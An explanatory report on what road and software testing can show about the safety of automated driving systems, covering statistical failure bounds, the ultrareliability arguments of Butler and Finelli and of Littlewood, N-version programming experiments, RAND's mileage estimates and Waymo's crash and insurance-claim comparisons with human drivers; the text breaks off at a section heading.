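# What testing can and cannot establish about the safety of self-driving cars and other learned systems

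## Learned driving systems and what a guarantee of their behaviour means

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole task of driving, within stated conditions, without a human driver. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers through city traffic, are a familiar example. Engineers train the core of such a system on data instead of writing rules for it, so nobody can work out from the code how it will respond to a particular street scene. Some engineers and companies think this matters less than it seems, because testing can put an upper limit on how often the system does harm and an authority can certify that limit. Others say that testing cannot show that harm is as rare as it needs to be, or that the certificate would rest on assumptions nobody can check.

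SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2, the car may warn the driver, brake in an emergency, steer and hold its speed, but a person is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. From level 3, the system does all of the driving while it is on. A level 3 system can still request that a person take over. A level 4 system has to be able to reach a safe stop by itself. A level 5 system would manage any road that a human driver could. SAE reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for levels 3 to 5, and robotaxis are level 4. The distinction between levels 2 and 3 matters when reading crash statistics, because a level 2 car's record reflects both the car and the person supervising it.

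Below level 5, an ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For example, an ODD might be the streets of a mapped district at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, without snow. Any failure rate is specific to an ODD, so a rate measured on dry suburban streets does not apply to motorways in fog.

### From sensors to steering

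Before it can steer, an ADS has to identify what surrounds the car (perception), forecast what those things will do in the next few seconds (prediction), and choose a path among them (planning). It relies on several kinds of sensor, and Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, explains what each adds in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture street signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A detailed map is another input, most useful where visibility is poor.

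Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how these readings lead to a manoeuvre. A fast neural network, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects with their attributes, along with "embeddings", long strings of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than defined by engineers. A slower network, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, processes the camera images to detect unusual situations that require general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the car should turn around even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear. Both networks feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates candidate trajectories for the car. These models are too large to run on board, so engineers train smaller "student"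 models to imitate them and run those in the car. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it.

So nearly every step between the sensor readings and the chosen path is learned in training. Early developers instead wrote separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing green lights. Waymo reports that it merged these into a few large models, which lets the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla and the British firm Wayve describe their systems in similar terms.

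A learned driving system can be unpredictable even if nothing in it is random. An engineer can replay a recorded scene and watch what the software does, but nobody can derive its response to a scene that no one has recorded, and almost every scene on a public road is new in some detail.

### The missing specification

Ordinary safety engineering starts from a specification, which states what a part must do precisely enough that engineers can check whether it does. An example is "The brakes shall reach full pressure within 150 milliseconds of the command." Pressure and time are measurable, so an engineer can test the brakes against this requirement or analyse their design for cases that would violate it.

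The driving software receives brightness values from cameras and distances from lidar. To check it against the requirement "the system shall detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" for every possible input, somebody would have to state which of the astronomically many arrays of these numbers contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that down, which is why engineers turned to training. A road worker waist-deep in a manhole, a child in a dinosaur costume and, for the purpose of braking, someone lying in the road all count as pedestrians, but a life-size picture of a footballer on the side of a bus does not. People sort these cases easily by judgement, but they could not give the rule in terms of pixels.

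Instead of the rule, developers have a large collection of examples labelled by people or other software. Testing the network on labelled images measures how often it agrees with those labels, but not how it will treat the costume that appears in none of the images. This is one reason the usual methods of assurance are unavailable. Self-driving cars rely on machine learning for their core functions, and in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) judged that such designs could not yet be proved correct, despite intense research.

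Partial specifications are possible. Engineers can require that the car never plan a path through an object it has detected, or never demand more grip than the tyres have, without defining "pedestrian". Zhao and colleagues see some hope in a simple safety subsystem that only stops the vehicle, since it might not need machine learning and engineers could then verify it by conventional methods. The validation layer in Waymo's cars is only partly like this. It checks trajectories against hard physical limits and traffic law, but Waymo describes it as "AI-based", and according to the company's 2025 account, the learned World Decoder supplies signals for the validation. The value of such a check depends on how independent its perception is from that used to plan the path, because if both rely on perception that has missed a pedestrian, the check can approve a path through her.

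### The claim and its three premises

If nobody can state what the software should do in every case, it may still be enough to know how often it goes wrong. Bounded unpredictability means not knowing what a system will do in each case but knowing an upper limit on how often it does harm. Human traffic already seems to have this property. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, estimates in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) that police recorded 6.18 million crashes in 2024. Nobody could have predicted each crash, but the total differed from the previous year's by 0.7 percent.

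The comparison makes the ADS look slightly better than it should, because the human figure averages over a vast number of drivers whose mistakes are mostly independent, whereas every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software and share the same flaw. The full claim is that testing can bound the rate of an ADS's harmful failures and that an authority can certify the bound. This claim still deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends on three premises and fails if any of them is false.

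1. **The counting premise:** the failures that matter are the ones that the test counts.
2. **The sampling premise:** the test sample represents future use.
3. **The rate premise:** the failure rate that testing can show is low enough.

Counting failures requires a definition of "failure", and the word has no fixed meaning in this field. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that it can mean a death, a crash, a near miss or a human takeover, depending on what the assessor cares about. A robotaxi that blocks the doors of a fire station may contribute to a death without hitting anything, and a count of collisions would miss it.

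For the sampling premise the same paper has a useful piece of notation. Let *x* be one concrete driving scenario, with every speed, position and weather value filled in, and let *D* be the set of all scenarios inside the ODD. Let *I(x)* equal 1 if the system fails in scenario *x* and 0 if it does not, and let *Op(x)* be the probability density with which *x* comes up in actual use. The probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario is then

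pfs = ∫ *I(x)* · *Op(x)* d*x*, taken over all of *D*.

In the formula, the failure rate can change because a software update alters *I*, or because a move to another city or a wet winter alters *Op* while the software stays the same. An ODD is only the set *D*, which lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs. Zhao and colleagues treat ordinary road miles as random draws from *Op*. Without that assumption, a tester could not infer anything from those miles about later ones.

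A system's failure rate can change with the mix of conditions it meets within its ODD, even if its software stays the same. Suppose a system fails once per million miles on dry roads and ten times per million on wet ones, and its ODD permits both. If 2 percent of the test miles are wet, the test will tend to produce about 1.2 failures per million miles. If the system is then used where 20 percent of miles are wet, the rate rises to 2.8.

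Supporting the premise that the rate is low enough requires calculating how low a rate a given mileage can demonstrate. Calculations published in 1993 for safety-critical software and in 2016 for cars gave discouraging results. The premise also requires a judgement about whether "low enough" means as safe as the average driver, a sober and attentive driver, or an airliner.

### Guarantee, bound, evidence, certificate

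Four notions run together in public argument about these cars, and much of the disagreement comes from swapping one for another.

A *guarantee* is a conclusion that must hold if its stated assumptions hold. For example, a car might be travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles an hour. The assumptions are that it begins to brake at most 0.3 seconds after its software registers an obstacle, and that it then loses at least 7 metres per second of speed every second. It covers at most 4.5 metres before the brakes act and about 16.1 metres afterwards, so it will stop short of any stationary obstacle that the software registers 21 metres ahead. No road test could make that conclusion firmer, but it applies only to obstacles that the software registers. With no specification for a pedestrian, nobody can derive that the software will register one.

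A *statistical bound* is an upper limit on a failure rate, stated at a given level of confidence. It is valid only if the test sample represents future use. An operator whose fleet has driven a million miles without a police-reported crash can state, at 95 percent confidence, that its crash rate in that kind of driving is below three per million miles, though a crash the next day would not contradict the bound.

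*Evidence* is a broader and weaker category that includes any observation that makes a safety claim more or less credible without settling it. Examples are a factory audit and a simulated run in which the car brakes in time for a child who runs out from behind a van. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, combines many kinds of evidence.

*Certification* is a formal decision by an authority or assessor that a product meets a requirement. For example, a transport ministry certifies an ADS when it checks the system against a regulation and approves it for motorway use. The decision may rest on a guarantee, a bound, other evidence or an inspection of paperwork, and it is no stronger than that support. A certificate can also be valid even though the requirement is too weak.

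Companies' own language blurs these distinctions. Waymo describes its aim as AI whose safety is "proven, not just promised", and cites a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Even if accurate, that figure is a statistical comparison, so "proven" here does not mean what it means in the braking example.

### What a clean record shows

The usual model treats failures as a Poisson process. Failures arrive at a constant average rate λ per mile, and what happens in one stretch of road has no influence on what happens in another. Under those assumptions the probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* miles is

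P(*k*) = e^(−λ*n*) · (λ*n*)^*k* / *k*!

and the probability of none at all is e^(−λ*n*).

A fleet that has driven *n* miles without a failure may have a true failure rate of zero, or it may have an appreciable rate and have been lucky. If the true rate is λ failures per mile, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λ*n*), which falls as λ rises. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this chance is 5 percent. Setting e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives λ*n* = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For one million miles without a failure, the bound is about three failures per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. One failure in that million would raise it to about 4.7 per million, and two would raise it to about 6.3.

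As Zhao and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper, the 95 percent figure means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the miles driven would be at most 5 percent. It is easy to misread as a 95 percent probability that this system's rate lies below the bound.

A design that passes a test at 95 percent confidence can have much less than a 95 percent chance of being good. Suppose developers submit 100 designs for a million-mile test, of which 90 fail at a rate of three per million miles and the other 10 practically never fail. About 4 or 5 of the bad designs will get through without a failure by luck, along with all 10 good ones. Nearly a third of the designs that pass are therefore bad, although each has passed the same test at 95 percent confidence. To estimate the probability that a given design is good, one needs to know what the designs were like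 before the test. Bayesian statistics expresses this as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which is then updated with the test results. People who are sure of their prior can conclude more from the same miles, but they will be misled if they have chosen it badly.

The confidence level also does not cover the assumptions of the statistical model. A constant failure rate requires what Zhao and colleagues call a "finalised" vehicle in unchanging surroundings, and they add that in practice developers update their vehicles during road testing. Waymo presents continual retraining on its own driving as a strength, and it probably is good engineering, but it means that the miles come from a succession of different systems. Adding those miles together requires stationarity, the assumption that the failure rate stays the same between the test period and later use. One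 argument for accepting this assumption as a first approximation, which the 2020 paper offers with reservations, is that a fixed safety subsystem could hold the overall rate steady while the learned parts change. The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. For example, a power cut that disables a city's traffic lights presents every car in the fleet with the same problem at the same time.

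### The human rates for comparison

The latest complete official US figures are for 2024. NHTSA publishes the death and injury rates. The crash rate is NHTSA's estimate of police-reported crashes divided by the 3.294 trillion miles Americans drove that year.

| United States, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million vehicle miles | One for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million miles |
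| People injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 1.4 million miles |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 188 | 530,000 miles |

NHTSA has newer estimates for deaths alone. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) estimates a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, down from 1.05 in the same period of 2025. The half-year rates are not comparable with the annual ones because the second half of the year is usually deadlier.

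The human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers against which an ADS is compared, therefore changes over time. It also varies from place to place. NHTSA estimates that the 2025 death rate ranged from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so the same robotaxi record could look poor against one state and excellent against another. The national average also includes alcohol-impaired drivers, and 30 percent of the deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes involving one. The crash figure of 188 per 100 million miles counts a collision between two cars once, so the average car is in a crash more often than that. An operator that reports every crash involving its own vehicles is measuring how often its cars are in crashes, so its rate is not directly comparable with that figure.

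With those cautions, the million crash-free miles can be compared with the human rates in the table. The miles support an upper bound of 300 crashes per 100 million miles, and the human rate is 188, so they do not show at 95 percent confidence that the fleet crashes less often than people do. Showing that would take about 1.6 million miles without a police-reported crash. The same million miles are almost no use for judging deaths, since 300 per 100 million is about 250 times the human rate of 1.19. An ADS a hundred times as deadly as the average driver would still have about a 30 percent chance of finishing the million miles without killing anyone.

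## The case that testing cannot certify very rare failures

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is ten times lower requires a failure-free test ten times longer. Aerospace engineers met this difficulty long before carmakers because they have to exclude rarer failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the requirement for civil aircraft flight controls as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, and mentions a figure of one in a trillion for some railway systems.

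In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that no practical test can show that software meets such a requirement. They define "ultrareliability" as a failure rate below one in ten million hours. They claim that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates this low, whether engineers test a single program, extrapolate from the faults they have repaired, or run several programs side by side.

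### Ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli treat software failures as random events that arrive at a constant rate, as statisticians treat crashes. Software does not wear out, and given the same input in the same state, it either always fails or never does. In their model, the randomness comes from the inputs. A program with a fault works until the outside world presents an input that triggers the fault, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

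Their example is a system whose probability of failing during a 10-hour mission must be 10⁻⁹. At a rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of at least one failure in 10 hours is 1 − e^(−10λ). Setting this equal to 10⁻⁹ gives

λ = −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) / 10 ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

so the mean time to failure, 1/λ, is about 10¹⁰ hours. Suppose engineers put *n* copies of the system on test, replace any copy that fails, and stop at the *r*th failure. The expected length of the test is

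*D* = (1/λ) · *r* / *n*.

If one copy is tested until its first failure, *D* is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is a million hours, or 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. Stopping at the first failure also gives a very uncertain estimate. To reach 95 percent confidence, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

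By the same arithmetic, modest targets need far less testing. A reactor protection system acts only when the reactor needs it, so engineers state its requirement as a probability *p* of failure per demand. The chance of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than *p* requires *n* = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − *p*) failure-free demands. That is about 4,600 demands for a failure probability of one in a thousand and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Littlewood reports that engineers tested the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with the larger number of demands.

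### Predicting from a clean record

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian inference to reach a similar conclusion in 1993. They calculated the chance that a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours.

The answer depends on the prior. To represent ignorance, suppose that before the test every value of λ is equally plausible. The probability of *t*₀ clean hours is e^(−λ*t*₀), so Bayes' theorem gives λ the density *t*₀ · e^(−λ*t*₀) after the test. Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−λ*t*), over that density gives

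P(survive another *t*) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀ · e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of completing another 1,000. To have a 99 percent chance, it would need 99,000 hours without failure. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over the next 10 hours, *t*₀ has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, which is also Butler and Finelli's figure.

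Ignorance can be represented by more than one prior. A prior proportional to 1/√λ, which favours low rates somewhat, raises the chance from 50 to 71 percent and cuts the testing required from ten billion hours to five billion, which is still impractical. A prior that reflected real knowledge of the system could improve both figures much more, and Bayesian critics of the argument begin with this point.

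### Extrapolating from repaired faults

When a program fails during testing, developers find the fault, repair it and resume testing, and the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this history and extrapolates it to estimate the latest version's failure rate. If the curve is trustworthy, developers can claim a low failure rate without a long test of the final program.

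Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In the one labelled A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six bugs. The line they fitted gives bug number *i* a failure probability *p*, where

ln *p* = 0.2358 − 1.415 · *i*,

so each bug is about a quarter as likely to show itself as the one before. A system that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a 10-hour mission, and to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement its failure probability per input must be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the fitted line, developers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs.

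The line also predicts how long testers would need to find each of the seventeen remaining bugs. Bug 23 causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take some 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also tried a more favourable case, in which A1 receives one input a minute and testers can run it a thousand times faster than real time. Finding the last bug still takes 42 years.

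The model does not save time, because testers can find a fault only when it causes a failure. A fault that causes one failure in a billion hours takes about a billion hours of testing to find, so repairing faults until the system reaches a given failure rate takes roughly as long as demonstrating that rate directly.

Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in real projects. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. He also cites data on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of running.

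His more serious objection, which applies at any level of reliability, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the earlier record contains no information about it. Littlewood's cautious remedy is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last fix. Under that rule, developers of driving software would have to restart the count every time they retrained the network.

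### Redundant versions

Aircraft designers guard against hardware failure by fitting several copies of a component. Butler and Finelli accept the usual calculation of how reliable this makes the hardware, because computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies fail more or less independently. Identical copies of a program share all their faults, so the proposal for software is N-version programming. Several teams write different programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output.

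If three versions each fail on a given input with probability *p*, and they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3*p*². For *p* = 10⁻⁶ this is 3 × 10⁻¹². A system that runs once a second would then fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour, well inside the ultrareliable region. Showing that one version has *p* below 10⁻⁶ takes only about three million inputs without a failure, or 35 days of running, whereas testing the hourly figure directly would take more than 30,000 years. The shorter test is enough only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the hourly probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

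Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

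Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. That is far too many shared failures to be chance. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 would have been expected, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

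Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program worked with limited precision, so the answers differed in borderline cases. Others missed one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university does not explain them.

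Versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each version independently fails on 10 percent of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Any two versions fail together on 1 percent of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest. A self-driving car that checks one neural network with another may have this problem, since low sun or an odd costume could be hard for both, particularly if they learned from the same recordings.

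Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, blamed the result on casual programming by students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than the programs in those Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also found that failures were not independent.

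The reply also contains evidence for redundancy. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a system of three programs with voting failed on about 40. If the programs failed independently, the 27 published failure rates would predict about one failure per million for the voting system. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They counted 429 shared failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Most of the possible trios never failed, but a million inputs without a failure only bounds a trio's failure probability at about three in a million.

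So redundancy helps, but nobody can say in advance by how much. Engineers could try to measure how often the versions fail together, but Butler and Finelli show that joint failures can also be too rare for testing to measure. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

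Airliners nevertheless fly with software that no such test has certified, and Littlewood acknowledges that the service records of recent aircraft had borne out the claims made for them. He questions what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service, which may be much less than they have achieved. Competent engineers are also sometimes wrong, and he gives the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as an example.

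### From hours to miles

Cars have an easier target than aircraft. The 2024 American traffic death rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average speed of 25 miles an hour. That is only moderate reliability on Butler and Finelli's scale, and it is some 3,000 times less demanding than their aircraft example. Deciding whether testing can certify a self-driving car therefore requires a separate calculation.

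*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American policy research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 death rate from human driving as its main benchmark. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

**Miles without a failure.** Here Kalra and Paddock use the rule of three in its general form. To show with confidence *C* that the failure rate per mile is no higher than *F*, a fleet needs

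*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

miles without a failure. With *C* = 0.95 and *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* is 275 million.

A test of 275 million miles without a death is the shortest that could suffice, and most acceptable cars would fail it. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe has a 22 percent chance, and even one ten times as safe would fail about one time in four, so a realistic test plan has to allow for some deaths.

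**Miles to estimate the rate.** Suppose a fleet has *x* fatal failures in *n* miles, so that its estimated rate is *x*/*n*. Under the Poisson model the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 · √*x* / *n*, which as a fraction of the estimate is 1.96/√*x*. The precision therefore depends only on the number of failures. For a margin of δ,

*x* = (1.96/δ)² and *n* = *x* / λ.

Estimating the rate to within 20 percent (δ = 0.2) requires about 96 deaths (*x*). At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. A safer fleet would have to drive farther, because its deaths would occur less often.

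**Miles to show an improvement.** Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the true, lower rate of the fleet. For the upper confidence limit to be expected to fall below λ₀, the fleet needs

*n* = λ₁ · (1.645 / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

miles, where 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence in a one-sided test. If the fleet is 20 percent safer than people, λ₁ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and *n* is about 5 billion. However, a test of that length has a power of only 50 percent, meaning that half the time it would miss the improvement. To raise the power to 80 percent, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, and *n* becomes 11.3 billion miles.

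Larger improvements take far fewer miles to show. An advantage of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles, but for a fleet that halves the death rate, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion. That figure is somewhat low, because the formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small numbers of deaths. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 1.8 billion.

Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as a known constant, though it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. They say that allowing for uncertainty in this rate would increase the number of test miles required. Supporting a weaker claim would take fewer miles. If regulators only needed to know that the cars were no more than 10 percent worse than human drivers, and the cars were in fact 20 percent better, the requirement would drop from 11.3 billion miles to about 5 billion.

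### Where the argument stops

The same formulas give far smaller numbers for more common events. The table shows Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes, all at 95 percent confidence.

| What the miles would show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
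| Rate within 20 percent, if equal to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent below the human one, at 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A few million failure-free miles would therefore be enough to show that a fleet injures people, or crashes, no more often than human drivers do. No real fleet drives that far without a crash, so the lower two rows are more realistic. They require tens or hundreds of millions of miles, which a large company could still drive. Kalra and Paddock were pessimistic about testing for injuries and crashes partly because of how long they expected the driving to take.

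To turn miles into years, they imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, which comes to 21.9 million miles a year. At that rate, 161 million miles would take about seven years and 11 billion miles about 500 years. No known fleet was that large in 2016. Google's had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

That assumption about fleet size no longer holds. Waymo alone reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, which would take the imaginary fleet about nine years to drive. When they judged the task impossible, Kalra and Paddock also assumed that developers had to finish it before releasing the cars to consumers, but robotaxi companies now gather most of their evidence by carrying passengers.

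A larger fleet can finish the test sooner, but it must drive the same total number of miles. About 52,000 cars would have to drive nonstop for a year to show a 20 percent reduction in deaths. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, about 99 people would die during the test.

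## The case that the driving record now shows safety

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Their formulas require far fewer miles for injuries, and supporters of the road record base their case on those. They argue that it is enough to compare crashes per mile with a fair human rate. Most of the dispute is about what makes the human rate fair.

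### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies that run automated cars on public roads to report their crashes, including minor ones that few human drivers would report. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. The company therefore compares its cars with human drivers on four more serious outcomes: any injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, an airbag deployment in the Waymo, and a serious injury or death. It counts these crashes regardless of who caused them, as long as something touched the Waymo and the Waymo was not parked.

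Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.

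NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes in which an airbag deploys or someone is seriously injured.

The other adjustment is for place. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their citywide rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown drives more where crashes are more common, so its weighted benchmark is 4.8.

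### From 7 million miles to 271 million

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (2024), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. It covered only 7.14 million miles. Their peer-reviewed follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025, enough to examine 11 types of crash separately.

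The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes of this type (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 percent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and no crash type was significantly more common. Across all types, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

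On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced figures that run to the end of June 2026. They were still its newest in late November.

| | Rider-only miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Serious-injury or fatal crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 0.02 | 0.39 |
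| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024, and three serious-injury or fatal crashes where it predicts 58. Because three is so few, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from roughly 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report, so the count could be slightly too low.

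Waymo's own injury rate varies much less between cities than the benchmark does. The difference between San Francisco's 90 percent reduction and Los Angeles's 65 percent therefore mostly reflects differences in the human drivers, or in the estimates of their crash rates. The weakest result by crash type is for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

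Raw crash totals are a poor guide to safety. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mainly because the fleet grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The article also reports that the rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. This drop doesn't show a tenfold improvement in safety, because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so many scrapes that counted in 2023 no longer do.

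### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, which people make against the insurer of whoever they think harmed them. These insurers pay only if their client is liable, so claims data reflect fault better than crash counts do. Claims data also include crashes that nobody reported to the police.

In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a second study, which covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's rate of property-damage claims was 88 percent lower than that of the whole driving population, and its rate of injury claims was 92 percent lower. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 percent,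 when the researchers compared Waymo with human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, many of which brake automatically in an emergency. Old cars in the benchmark therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

This is only partly an outside check, since some of the authors also wrote Waymo's own crash studies.

### A check by the insurers' institute

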